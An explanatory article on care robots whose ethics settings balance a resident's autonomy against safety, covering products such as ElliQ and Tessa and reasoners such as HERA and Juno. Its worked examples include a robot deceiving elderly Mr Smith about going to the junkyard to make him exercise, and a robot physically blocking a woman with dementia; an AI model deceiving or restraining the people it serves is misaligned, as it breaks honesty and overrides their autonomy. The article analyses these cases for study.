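# Care robots with several ethical principles and adjustable priorities

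## What an ethics setting in a care robot is

Care robots help older or disabled people in their own homes or in care homes. They give reminders, fetch things, watch for accidents and keep people company. Some of this help can conflict with what the person wants, so researchers have proposed robots that evaluate their options against ethical principles before acting. A few proposals let the person or their family adjust how the robot balances those principles. An ethics setting is an adjustment of this kind. Someone makes it after the robot has been built, and it changes how the robot ranks its possible actions or which of them it may take.

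In an invented case, a woman of 84 with moderate dementia gets up at night and starts walking without her frame. Her robot can leave her alone, remind her of the frame, call her daughter, or block her way. If the robot leaves her alone, she can do what she set out to do, but she may fall. A reminder interferes with her very little, but she may not take it in or may soon forget it. Calling the daughter wakes her and reveals what her mother is doing in her own bedroom, and it prevents a fall only if the daughter can get there in time or persuade her mother to sit down. Blocking the woman's way seems safest, but it overrides her wishes completely, and she could still fall if she is frightened and tries to squeeze past the robot in the dark.

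The reasoner is the part of the robot's software that compares these actions and judges which are ethically acceptable. The woman is the resident, the person the robot assists, wherever she lives. Her autonomy is her ability to set her own goals and choose how to pursue them. Her safety is her freedom from avoidable pain, injury and death. Both definitions stay close to those in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014), which sets out an ethical framework for a European project that adapted a humanoid household robot as a companion for older people. The paper separates autonomy from independence, which is the ability to act on one's choices without anyone else's help or permission. A woman who needs an arm to lean on has lost some independence, but she may still decide where she walks.

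Dementia complicates this because it affects capacity, which is the legal ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. Capacity is judged separately for each decision, so a diagnosis alone does not determine whether someone has it. The woman may be able to decide which visitors to see but not whether to sell her flat. Capacity can also come and go. At breakfast she may understand what a fall could do to her and prefer that risk to having a machine in her way, but at three in the morning she may not know that she needs a walking frame. Legal systems differ in the tests they apply. When a person lacks capacity for a decision, a surrogate, such as an attorney, a guardian or a relative, makes it for her. The daughter is not necessarily her mother's surrogate just because the robot calls her.

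### Four things a setting can change

A setting might change the ethical principle itself. If the reasoner permits only the action with the best total consequences, blocking the doorway is acceptable whenever the expected harm of a fall outweighs the distress and loss of liberty, provided that no gentler action does better. Under a principle that forbids harming someone as a means to a good end, blocking may be forbidden however bad the fall would be, because the robot would be restraining her to keep her upright, and restraint may count as a harm.

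Alternatively, the principle can stay fixed while the setting changes how much weight each value gets. A designer might express the weights as numbers or as a ranking. Either way, giving safety more weight tends to shift the reasoner's choice from the reminder towards the call or the blocked door.

A family could also set the level of risk at which the robot acts. For example, it might step in only if a fall is likely, or only if the likely injury is serious. This level is easy to confuse with the weight given to safety, because a reasoner that gives safety more weight will step in at a lower risk. But a general weight on safety affects every decision the robot makes, from meals to visitors, whereas someone could change the risk level just for night-time walking. Sorell and Draper argue for a high risk level. If an older person would rather have bruises for a week than stay seated or use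 a walker, they think the robot should let her get up, as others would let a younger adult. They concede that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90.

The simplest setting switches one behaviour on or off. Sorell and Draper suggest it for a case much like this one: the user could turn off the robot's prompts to use a walking frame, and perhaps turn them back on later. A resident or relative can predict what a switch will do, but it doesn't adjust to circumstances. With the prompts off, the robot won't remind the user to take the frame even when the floor is wet.

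Voice, language and speed of movement are comfort settings rather than ethics settings, because they change how the robot carries out an action but not which action it chooses. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (Higgins, Potter and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds in its list of requirements, which came from seven British workshops with older people, carers and health professionals. It lists adjustable levels of monitoring and robot autonomy among the robot's functions, and puts language options and the ability to understand regional speech under cultural requirements. Autonomy here means how much the robot does on its own initiative, not the resident's autonomy. The two kinds of setting overlap a little, since a volume too low for the woman to hear the reminder has the same effect as switching reminders off.

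### Why leave the balance open, and why that is contentious

The argument for adjustable priorities starts from the fact that people differ in the risks they will accept. One resident would risk a broken wrist to walk about unwatched at night, while another would be terrified to do so. In workshops run by Higgins and colleagues, every group that considered imaginary robot designs thought it essential that the robot adapt to its user. Participants accepted monitoring if it suited the user's needs and frailty, and some wanted the person receiving the service to have control. The participants were a small, self-selecting sample. Nobody asked them to rank autonomy against safety, so the workshops are better evidence that people want adjustable priorities than of how they would set them.

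Whom a designer asks also matters. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a comparative study of caregivers' views, found that safety was among their most salient moral concerns. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a study of several groups with a stake in elder care, participants brought up autonomy less often than safety. The researchers suspect that their scenario explains part of the gap, since autonomy came up mostly when residents refused therapy sessions, while safety mattered throughout. Still, a manufacturer that used answers like these to fix a single balance between the two would probably favor safety, and the resident who would rather risk bruises than lose autonomy would be unable to change it.

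Someone other than the resident may well choose the setting, and the resident may then be unable to change it. Suppose the daughter picks a setting that lets the robot block the door. At three in the morning her mother pushes at the robot, protests and gives up. Her objection has no effect because she cannot find the setting, may not remember that it exists, and has nobody else in the room to help. The robot also cannot easily distinguish a considered protest from a confused one. Sorell and Draper discuss the extreme example of a user who orders a lifting robot to drop him from a balcony. They think programmers have good reason to make the robot refuse even if the wish is competent, because the robot could not normally determine that it was. The same difficulty applies, at lower stakes, when a woman waves away her walking frame.

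The daughter has interests too. She can sleep if the robot blocks the door instead of calling her. Some of these robots are openly meant to relieve carers. An official at North Lincolnshire council told The Independent that the council used Genie, a British home-care robot, for prompts and reminders that reduce carers' stress. Sorell and Draper consider the suggestion that an older person should have less freedom to take risks as she depends more on others, since an injury adds to their work as well. They are not persuaded, and put the burden of proof on the carers.

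But they were writing about people who had capacity, with moderate physical disability and nearly intact cognition. Their priority for autonomy does not automatically apply to a woman with moderate dementia. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* distinguishes the right to decide without well-meant interference from "incapacitated autonomy", the condition of someone who lacks the abilities needed to make a sound decision. A setting far towards autonomy is also dangerous for someone in that condition, because the robot does not intervene when she takes a risk she does not understand.

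### What the robots on sale allow in late 2026

Few assistive robots have reached the market. Apart from robotic vacuum cleaners, the closest thing many older people have to a caregiving robot is a voice-controlled speaker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026).

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a talking tabletop device that looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen. It costs at least $40 a month after a $250 initiation fee, according to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The resident holds most of the controls. An 88-year-old user in the article sometimes tells the device to leave him alone for a while, and users can ask it to forget details about them. They can also choose their own health goals, as AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* notes. Intuition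 Robotics promises on its ElliQ questions page to share information with relatives or a caregiver only on the resident's explicit instruction.

According to its listing, Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Connect* app lets relatives keep track of medication and suggest reminders, which go to the resident "for their approval". Relatives can then check each reminder's status. One primary contact, whom the company's ElliQ page for families calls the caregiver, can use all the features. For care organisations, ElliQ's *The AI companion for happier, healthier aging* advertises remote monitoring, medication management and real-time alerts.

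Accounts of who sets the goals differ somewhat. The Robot Report's *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025) described caregivers setting care goals that the device then promotes in the home. In *Negotiating independence*, Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) reported the company's assurance that goals from relatives or clinicians take effect only once the user agrees. They also report that the device detects subtle changes in sleep, mood and activity and can alert clinicians and family. They do not report whether the resident can turn this feature off, though the company's general promise about consent may cover it.

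ElliQ would do little for the woman in the night-time case. It sits on a table and stays silent at night unless she calls it. Its maker does not offer it as an emergency device and did not design it for people with severe cognitive impairment. Its safeguards also depend on a resident who can give or refuse consent and knows what she is agreeing to.

Tessa, a small talking robot from the firm Tinybots, divides control differently. The reporter Madeleine van de Wouw describes it as arriving "empty headed", with example scripts that the caregiver adapts through an app. According to *Handleiding Tessa* (2024), a manual from the Dutch care provider Zorgring, staff or relatives enter the messages and can script how the robot responds to the resident's answer. In Antwerp, the home-nursing organisation Wit-Gele Kruis (2026) sets the messages that a patient's care requires and leaves messages about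 birthdays and television programmes to relatives. The nurse and relatives can both see in the app what Tessa says and what the patient answers. The organisation recommends the robot for people with early dementia, among others. According to VGN's *Zorgrobot Tessa* (2023), a Dutch factsheet, one thing that makes Tessa work is that the support worker and client decide together what the robot is for. That depends on the support worker, however, since the robot does only what someone has programmed it to do.

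Stretch 4, a wheeled robot, comes closer to the night-time case. Hello Robot launched it in May and sells it for nearly $30,000, Fortune (2026) reports. A laboratory at the University of New Hampshire (UNH) is piloting one in the home of Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia. The robot asks him whether he wants to exercise and waits for a yes or no. His programmed care protocol also covers meals, medicine and the evening routine, and the robot waits until he has entered the bathroom before prompting him to wash. Researchers at UNH describe home sensors that trigger reminders, alerts or assistance, so current machines could both give the reminder and call the daughter. Someone has to write the rule for each in advance, and the published accounts of the pilot don't describe any control for adjusting the robot's general balance between autonomy and safety.

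Other makers advertise monitoring more than adjustable settings. ZuoWei Technology's *ZUOWEI Unveils Humanoid Care Robots to Address Global Aging Challenges* (2026) advertises round-the-clock safety monitoring and help with bathing, toileting and feeding, but doesn't mention controls for the person receiving care. Devanthro's *Care sector* also describes constant monitoring, through a humanoid that relatives can operate themselves. According to The Robot Report, owners of NEO, 1X's general household humanoid, can make parts of the home off limits and have the robot blur people's faces. These are privacy controls, but making a bedroom off limits would also keep the robot away from someone who had fallen there.

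None of these descriptions shows a control over the ethical principle, the weights, or the level of risk at which the robot steps in. ElliQ's request for consent before it informs a relative is the closest to an ethics setting, because the answer permits or forbids one ethically significant action. But it governs only that function, and nothing indicates that a reasoner compares the action with the alternatives. Oitzman and Demaitre describe the company's "ethics model" as a layer of software that intercepts medical advice and checks for signs of a mental health crisis, and they mention no user control over it. A maker may have controls that it does not advertise, so this is fairly weak evidence about the market as a whole.

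In research, ethical reasoning software is still partly a proposal. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton write in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that robots for people with mild cognitive impairment "will need sufficient ethical guidance functions" before they can take on medication reminders and safety checks. Their pilot, with 11 older adults and nine family care partners, used a humanoid robot trained for conversation and emotional support. Their ethical software, which is still planned, would weigh the agent's character, the deed and its consequences when commands conflict or when a patient has not asked for a medicine that is due.

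## Building a reasoner that applies several ethical principles

HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agent, is a software library that checks a robot's possible actions against several ethical principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) offers it as an alternative to two common designs. In one, a programmer labels particular actions as forbidden. In the other, the robot picks the action with the best total outcome, which can mean doing considerable harm to achieve it. HERA instead applies a principle to a description of a situation to work out which actions the principle permits. It can then apply another principle to the same description.

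The paper gives three reasons for using more than one ethical principle. An action that is permissible under several principles may be acceptable to more people. When the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate, signal that it is uncertain and ask a human. Designers can also build "different robot personalities" by giving robots different moral views.

The point about acceptability is a conjecture, since agreement between a few principles that researchers picked doesn't show that residents agree. The point about hesitation has slightly more support. Lindner and colleagues cite preliminary results from a psychological study in which two of HERA's principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. The idea of personalities comes closest to an ethics setting, because a robot with a different principle could choose from different actions. But the paper describes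 no control that would let a resident or a daughter change the principle.

### Describing a situation

Before HERA can evaluate a situation, someone must describe it as a causal agency model, which is formally a list of six parts, (A, C, F, I, u, W).

- A holds the actions, such as lying. Refraining from action is an entry of its own.
- C holds the possible consequences, each of which is either true or false.
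- F holds an equation for each consequence that states what makes it true. If c1 stands for a false belief and c2 for being motivated, the equation c2 := c1 makes the person motivated exactly when he has the false belief.
- I lists what the robot intends by each action. It always includes the action itself, and it may include only consequences that the action influences.
- u gives each action and consequence a utility, a whole number that is positive for good things and negative for bad ones. The absence of a consequence can have a utility too.
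- W holds the options. In each option the robot performs exactly one action.

The equations must not be circular. This lets the software first calculate the consequences that depend only on the chosen action, then those that depend on the ones just calculated, and so on until it has calculated them all.

Some principles also depend on what caused what, which HERA determines with a but-for test. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To check the second condition, the software sets the supposed cause to false, overriding its equation, and recalculates everything that follows. The condition is met if the outcome no longer occurs. HERA calls every consequence that an action causes in this sense "direct", even one at the end of a long chain.

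### Three principles as formal conditions

The utilitarian principle adds up the utilities of everything that holds in an option. It permits the option if no alternative has a higher total, so it permits all options that tie for the highest total. The robot's intentions and the means it uses do not affect the result.

The Pareto principle compares options without summing their utilities. One option dominates another if it keeps all of the other's good consequences, brings no bad consequence that the other lacks, and either adds a good consequence or avoids one of the other's bad ones. The principle permits every option that no other option dominates. It uses only the sign of each utility, so a harm of −1 blocks domination as much as a harm of −100.

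The principle of double effect permits an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The robot intends nothing bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. The robot intends something good: u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: no consequence with a negative utility is a but-for cause of a consequence with a positive one.
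5. The good is in proportion to the bad: the utilities of the action's direct consequences add up to more than zero.

HERA's proportionality condition is looser than the one philosophers usually state, which requires a proportionately grave reason to accept a harm. In HERA, any positive balance is enough, even a balance of 1.

The library also contains a do-no-harm principle, which the 2017 paper mentions but doesn't define.

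### A lie to Mr Smith

In one of the paper's examples, a robot in the home of the elderly Mr Smith must get him to exercise and eat healthily, but he is very unmotivated. The robot tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. This is untrue, but he believes it and starts doing his daily exercises.

The model has two actions, lying and refraining. The lie causes a false belief, the false belief motivates Mr Smith, the motivation leads him to exercise, and exercise makes him healthy. The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and ill health −5. Health is the only consequence the robot intends.

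If the robot lies, the total utility is −1 + 5 = 4. If it doesn't lie, Mr Smith stays unhealthy and the total is −5, since the paper assigns no utility to his not being deceived. The utilitarian principle therefore permits only the lie.

Under the Pareto principle, the robot may either lie or refrain from lying. Neither option dominates the other, because lying brings a good that refraining lacks and a harm that refraining avoids.

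Double effect forbids the lie, even though it meets most of the principle's conditions. This version of the model treats the act of lying as neutral, the robot intends only Mr Smith's health, and the consequences add up to 4. But the false belief is a means to the good outcome. If Mr Smith saw through the robot's story, his motivation would disappear, and with it the exercise and then his health. The false belief is therefore something bad that is a but-for cause of something good, and the principle rules that out however large the benefit. Double effect does permit a bystander to switch a runaway trolley away from five people towards one, because the one death does nothing to save the five and so counts as a side effect.

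How double effect applies to refraining is less clear. Lindner and colleagues mark the principle as not applicable in their table of verdicts, but write in the text that refraining is permissible because it causes nothing. Taken literally, the conditions would forbid refraining, because a robot that does nothing intends no good consequence. This matters for care robots because they repeatedly have to decide whether to leave someone alone.

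### How one modelling choice changes the verdict

All of these verdicts depend on numbers and causal links that Lindner and colleagues chose. Changing one of them and applying the paper's definitions again gives these results:

| Model | Utilitarian principle permits | Pareto principle permits | Double effect and the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Only the lie | Both options | Forbids it |
| False belief has utility −11 | Only refraining | Both options | Forbids it |
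| False belief has utility 0 | Only the lie | Only the lie | Permits it |
| The robot's plea motivates Mr Smith whether or not he believes it | Only the lie | Both options | Permits it |
| The −1 belongs to the act of lying, not to the false belief | Only the lie | Only the lie | Forbids it |

If the false belief is valued at −11, the lie scores −6 and refraining −5, so the utilitarian verdict reverses. The tipping point is −10 because the model counts health twice, as +5 when Mr Smith has it and −5 when he lacks it. Without the penalty for ill health, the tipping point would be −5. The situation doesn't determine which value is right, and a man who hates the idea of a machine deceiving him in his own home might well insist on the larger penalty.

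If the false belief does no harm, refraining has no advantage left and the lie dominates it. The Pareto principle then requires the lie instead of only allowing it. Double effect now also permits the lie, because the chain leading to health no longer contains anything bad.

The effect of changing the causal link is more surprising because every utility stays the same. Perhaps Mr Smith exercises because he enjoys the robot's fuss, whether or not he believes it. He still ends up with a false belief, but he would exercise without it. The false belief is now a side effect, so the principle of double effect permits it.

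Lindner and colleagues suggest the last version themselves, for people who think lying is wrong in itself rather than because of its consequences. Double effect still forbids the lie, now because the act itself is bad. But the other two principles, as the paper defines them, depend only on consequences, so removing the −1 makes them more favourable to the lie. Its utilitarian score rises from 4 to 5, and the Pareto principle now forbids the robot to refrain from lying.

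The but-for test can also give odd results when a harm has more than one possible cause. In another of the paper's examples, a crew can save three passengers on an overloaded boat by throwing the biggest person into the sea. Double effect permits this because he would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) concede a related weakness in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, which is that under the test, shooting a man who is already dying of poison does not cause his death. Similarly, if a care home resident would become distressed that night whether or not a robot restrained her, a model could classify the restraint as not causing her distress.

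The person who writes the model sets part of the ethics before anyone chooses a principle, perhaps without noticing. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report that a utility of −1 for having the lights on was enough to stop a simulated smart home from evacuating people in a fire.

### IMMANUEL, the robot that explains its verdicts

HERA returns a verdict and a record of which conditions an action met or broke. Lindner and colleagues built a robot, IMMANUEL, that turns this record into speech. The robot is based on InMoov, an open-source humanoid design, and its name stands for "Interactive Moral Machine bAsed oN mUltiple Ethical principLes". It fills in sentence patterns from a database according to the principle and the verdict. For example, it can explain that the principle of double effect forbids lying to Mr Smith because "doing so would mean to utilize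 a bad means". The database also contains movements meant to make the robot look as if it is thinking.

Unlike a bare refusal, an explanation like this shows which condition the action broke. It doesn't include the reason a false belief is worth −1 and Mr Smith's health +5, and he would have to learn that these values exist before he could dispute them.

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had people talk with the robot IMMANUEL about whether a lie was permissible in a given situation. The robot first signalled uncertainty, then disagreed with the participant and asked for a justification. A robot with several principles can disagree honestly, in a sense, because it can often find a principle that supports the opposing view. The HERA group concluded from earlier experiments that the robot can help some people become aware of their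 own moral standpoints. This supports using it as a discussion partner more strongly than it supports letting the same software govern a robot that looks after someone.

Lindner and colleagues also worry that people may expect different ethical decisions from robots than from humans. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, examined how people blame robots in various dilemmas. They open with an elderly man in poor health whose assistant robot cooks healthy food and exercises with him, a setting close to Mr Smith's. They conclude that rules or values may suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation. This counts against making the utilitarian principle the default for someone like Mr Smith. But blame reflects how people judge a robot's conduct, which may differ from what a resident wants from a robot at home.

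### Adding Kant's humanity formula

HERA's original principles evaluate what happens regardless of whom it happens to. Applying Kant's humanity formula requires knowing who is affected, because the formula forbids treating a person merely as a means and not also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen therefore added a list of moral patients (the people an action may affect) and a record of whether each action or consequence affects them for better or worse. Their model also replaces intentions with goals and leaves out utilities.

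An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them. Lindner and Bentzen give two readings of "means". On the narrow reading, an action uses someone as a means if it affects them through something that helps bring about a goal. The broad reading includes everyone affected by any direct consequence of the action, even as a side effect. Under either reading, the formula permits an action if everyone it uses as a means is also treated as an end.

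In the main illustration, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Nobody suffers, and both utilitarianism and double effect would allow the gift. The Kantian principle forbids it because Bob uses Alice's happiness without having it as a goal. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the principle permits the gift, even though the action and its effects are the same.

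The definitions would permit the lie to Mr Smith. His false belief serves the robot's goal, so the robot uses him as a means, but the goal is his own health, so it also treats him as an end. This result is awkward for a principle named after Kant, who condemned lying. Lindner and Bentzen do model a false promise that their principle forbids, in which Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends never to repay it. The principle forbids this because Bob's goal harms Alice. Lindner and Bentzen also point out that the principle sometimes permits actions that double effect forbids, such as a man amputating his own leg to survive, where the harm is a means to the benefit.

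For the same reason, the principle would permit a robot to block a resident's way to keep her from falling. It would forbid blocking her if the only goal were to let her daughter sleep, because the robot would be using the resident for someone else's benefit, but would permit it if the resident's own safety were also a goal. The principle therefore gives her some protection from being used for other people's convenience, but very little from interference for her own good.

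The formula can also permit people to do nothing when they could help. If Alice is drowning, Bob may walk on, because he isn't using her for anything. To deal with this, Lindner and Bentzen add a rule to choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to model another of Kant's examples, the duty to develop one's own talents.

### From single actions to plans and changing situations

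A care robot usually performs a series of actions, such as reminding someone, waiting, reminding her again and then calling a relative. Twenty reminders might amount to harassment even if each one is harmless. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends ethical principles from single actions to whole plans and examines how much computation it takes to judge a plan. A journal article, *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans*, followed in 2020. Other work from 2019 listed on the University of Freiburg's *Felix Lindner Publications* page covers how to extract the reasons behind a verdict and how people perceive an ethical robot that is uncertain.

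A model can also go out of date within a day. People need to see in the evening but not while they sleep, so the value of having a light on changes at bedtime. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built a system called Juno to handle such changes (*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, 2021). Dennis and Fisher describe it as a re-implementation of HERA within MCAPL, a framework for writing software agents and checking them mathematically.

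Juno works in a cycle. It takes in facts about its surroundings, infers further facts from them and determines which contexts apply. A context consists of a condition, such as "it is night", and a list of changes to a default model. In one smart-home example, being able to see has a utility of 10 by default. At night, its utility is 0 and being awake has a utility of −1. Juno applies the changes, builds a new HERA model, finds which actions are permitted and carries out one. Two contexts that can apply at the same time must not assign different utilities to the same thing.

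In the smart home, the utilitarian and Kantian principles can lead to different actions. Noisy children become quiet if the system switches on their games console. With the utilitarian principle, Juno switches it on whenever a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents, unless there is a fire. With the Kantian principle, it does so only for the presents, because in the model children benefit from present-wrapping but not from their parent's television. The Kantian principle can only rule actions out, so Dennis and colleagues used the utilitarian one to choose among those that were left.

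Building Juno also showed how hard these models are to write. Dennis and colleagues realised that users would struggle to specify the goals of every action, so they asked instead for a single list of goals for the whole system. Juno treats a consequence as a goal of an action if the action causes it and it is on that list.

A designer could use contexts to make the woman's robot give more weight to preventing falls at night, since she understands the danger at breakfast but may not at three in the morning. The robot can use a clock to detect that it is night, but it has no equally simple way to detect whether she understands the risk. A rule based on the time would therefore treat her as confused even on nights when she is lucid. Dennis and colleagues are careful about what their software can settle. They ask whose ethics it captures and whom designers consult or leave out.

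### Separating what is good from what is right

In HERA, the modeller attaches a utility to each consequence in each situation. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) instead describes a system with four parts, written in a form of logic programming. An action model simulates what happens, and a causal model traces which events led to which. A model of the Good then specifies which events are good or bad and by how much. Finally, a model of the Right applies ethical principles to sort the actions into permissible and impermissible. A modeller can replace one part without changing the others.

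The Good can consist of values that events display or of rights that events violate. The weight of an event depends on how many people it involves and on the weights given to their group and to the value or right at stake. Berreby and colleagues suggest that a richer version could let these weights depend on each other, since autonomy might be essential for adults and safety for children. This passing example is almost the adjustment that a care robot would need, but it also shows how easily a designer could give a whole group, such as residents with dementia, the weights meant for children.

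They try out eight principles on an invented medical dilemma. A doctor has three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease and simulates giving each to 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma has a catch. Thirty of its 50 cures require organs from the 30 patients who died.

At first the doctor values helpfulness, so cures count for a treatment and killings count against it. The net scores are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. Double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma uses deaths as a means to cures. A principle that compares the worst outcomes permits only Alpha, which kills the fewest. A ban on killing forbids all three treatments, and so does the system's version of Kant's formula.

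Berreby and colleagues then replace helpfulness with the right to life and change nothing else. Act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha. The result reverses because an event that involves people without violating their right counts as good, so the 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged add as much to its score as cured patients do. Alpha scores 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40. Double effect now permits Alpha as well as Beta.

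Compared with HERA, this arrangement makes the modeller's influence easier to see. The doctor's idea of what is good is written in a few separate lines, which someone who disagrees can find and change. A weight on helpfulness also applies to every event that displays it, whereas in HERA a family that wanted more weight on autonomy would need someone to revise the utilities model by model. But Berreby and colleagues overstate their case when they speak of moving the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself", because the programmer still has to enter the weights and specify which events display which values.

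Programmers also have to translate the principles themselves. The system's version of Kant's formula forbids an action if it causes any event that involves people and is not an aim of the action, even a side effect on one person. The narrow reading in HERA ignores side effects, so it permits a bystander to turn the trolley towards the one person, which the other version would forbid. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is only one of many possible translations. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 such systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) warn that computer scientists who don't consult a philosopher may implement a faulty version of a theory. Consulting one would not have settled this case, because both versions are defensible readings of the same sentence. A family that selected "Kantian" from a menu would get quite different behaviour depending on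 whose software the robot used.

### What the model leaves out

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that writing the models by hand is a limitation. An extension lets the robot revise its beliefs about what humans value, but someone still has to supply the causal links. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, judges HERA much more ethically flexible than other attempts but shares this concern, because a human must build the causal models in advance and the robot cannot revise them when circumstances change. Researchers can prepare a model of one lie or one trolley problem in a laboratory, but in a home someone would have to foresee the wet floor, the visiting grandchild and the new medicine that makes the resident dizzy, and decide how each changes the causal links.

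The original model also doesn't represent the affected people separately, as Lindner and colleagues point out. Mr Smith is both the person deceived and the person who benefits, but the utilities would be the same if he were deceived and someone else became healthier. In the night-time case, the model would combine the mother's distress and her daughter's lost sleep into a single total. The Kantian extension records who gains and who loses. Juno stores that record in the same model as the utilities, but each principle uses only the parts it needs, so the utilitarian total still doesn't depend on who loses.

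The restriction to yes-or-no consequences may be the most serious one for a robot that watches for falls. A model can include the woman falling or not falling, but not a one-in-twenty chance that she falls. Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes to future work. A modeller could get round this by shrinking the utility, for instance by entering a possible fall as −2 where a certain one would be −40. The sums would work, but a single number would then combine the chance of a fall with its seriousness, and a family could not change the level of risk at which the robot steps in without someone recalculating the utilities.

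## Choosing one action when the principles disagree

HERA's three principles give different verdicts on whether the robot in Mr Smith's home may lie about the junkyard. The utilitarian principle permits only the lie, the Pareto principle permits both lying and refraining, and the principle of double effect forbids the lie. A designer therefore needs a rule for choosing one action from these verdicts.

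### Four ways to combine the verdicts

The strictest rule permits an action only if every principle permits it. For Mr Smith this leaves no option, because double effect forbids the lie and the utilitarian principle forbids refraining from it. More generally, the utilitarian principle permits only one option unless several tie for best. If another principle forbids that option, the robot has no permitted choice, and it can't avoid choosing because doing nothing is also an option.

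Under majority rule, the lie passes because two of the three principles permit it. The Pareto principle permits refraining and the utilitarian principle forbids it, so whether refraining also passes depends on double effect, on which Lindner and colleagues' table and text differ. If the table is right and double effect does not apply to refraining, the vote on refraining is tied and only the lie has a majority. If the text is right and double effect permits refraining, both options have a majority, and majority rule does not settle which to choose.

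The count also depends on which principles the designer included. The utilitarian and Pareto principles both judge only consequences, so consequence-based reasoning has two of the three votes. Without the Pareto principle, the vote on the lie would be tied. Voting is harder when some theories score actions and others only permit or forbid them. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, report that Ecoffet and Lehman had this difficulty with a voting procedure for moral theories. HERA avoids it by reducing each principle's judgment to yes or no, but then a narrow utilitarian advantage counts as much as a large one.

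A third rule follows one principle that the user has chosen, but this does not always produce a single action either. The Pareto principle allows both options, and adding a tie-breaker such as the utilitarian principle, as Juno does, would again select the lie. If the user never chooses, the robot follows whatever principle its maker installed.

The last rule is to stop and ask a person, as Lindner and colleagues suggest for cases where the principles conflict.

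| Combining rule | If double effect permits refraining | If double effect does not apply to refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Every principle must agree | No option | No option |
| Majority | Both options | Only the lie |
| User chose the utilitarian principle | Only the lie | Only the lie |
| User chose the Pareto principle | Both options | Both options |
| User chose double effect | Only refraining | No option with a clear verdict |
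| Ask a person | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |

### Asking, and what happens if nobody answers

The robot can't ask Mr Smith whether to lie to him without revealing the lie. It could ask his daughter, or it could have asked him months earlier whether he would mind a lie that got him to exercise. While it waits for the daughter's answer, it is not lying to him, so it is already violating the utilitarian principle. Mr Smith misses a day's exercise if the robot waits a day. But if the robot waits for the daughter of the woman walking without her frame at three in the morning to wake up, it has in effect chosen to leave the woman alone.

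Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, aim to resolve conflicts such as safety against autonomy through exchanges between people and machines. Any such design needs a time limit and an action to take when it runs out. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, give an example of both. A resident tells a monitoring robot not to follow her into the bathroom, so it waits outside. If she takes much longer than usual (they suggest one standard deviation above normal), it goes in or alerts a care worker. Her health, memory and history of falls could shorten or lengthen the wait.

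They also note that a needless alert can take a care worker away from someone who needs help more. That is a reason not to have the robot ask someone every time the principles disagree, especially in a care home at night. More questionably, they suggest that a robot should perhaps always put well-being before autonomy when a patient is considered unable to decide, for example because of dementia. A patient's capacity varies with the decision and from hour to hour, so a diagnosis is a poor basis for applying such a rule.

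### Judging a choice by how defensible it would look later

In hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, the person deciding imagines each way a choice could turn out and checks whether they could still defend it, given what they knew at the time, rather than counting verdicts. In Hansson's example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she has nothing, but she can say that an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has no such defence for passing up the chance of the holiday, so she should toss the coin.

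Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program. For each possible outcome of each action, the program generates an argument that the action was acceptable. It then compares that outcome with the outcomes of the other actions, using two questions:

1. Did this outcome violate a moral principle that the other outcome did not?
2. Was this action more likely to violate the principle than the other action?

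The argument fails only if both answers are yes. The second question keeps a sensible gamble from being rejected just because it happens to turn out badly. An action is permissible if none of its arguments fail. If no action is permissible, the program adds up the probabilities of each action's defensible outcomes and picks the action with the highest sum.

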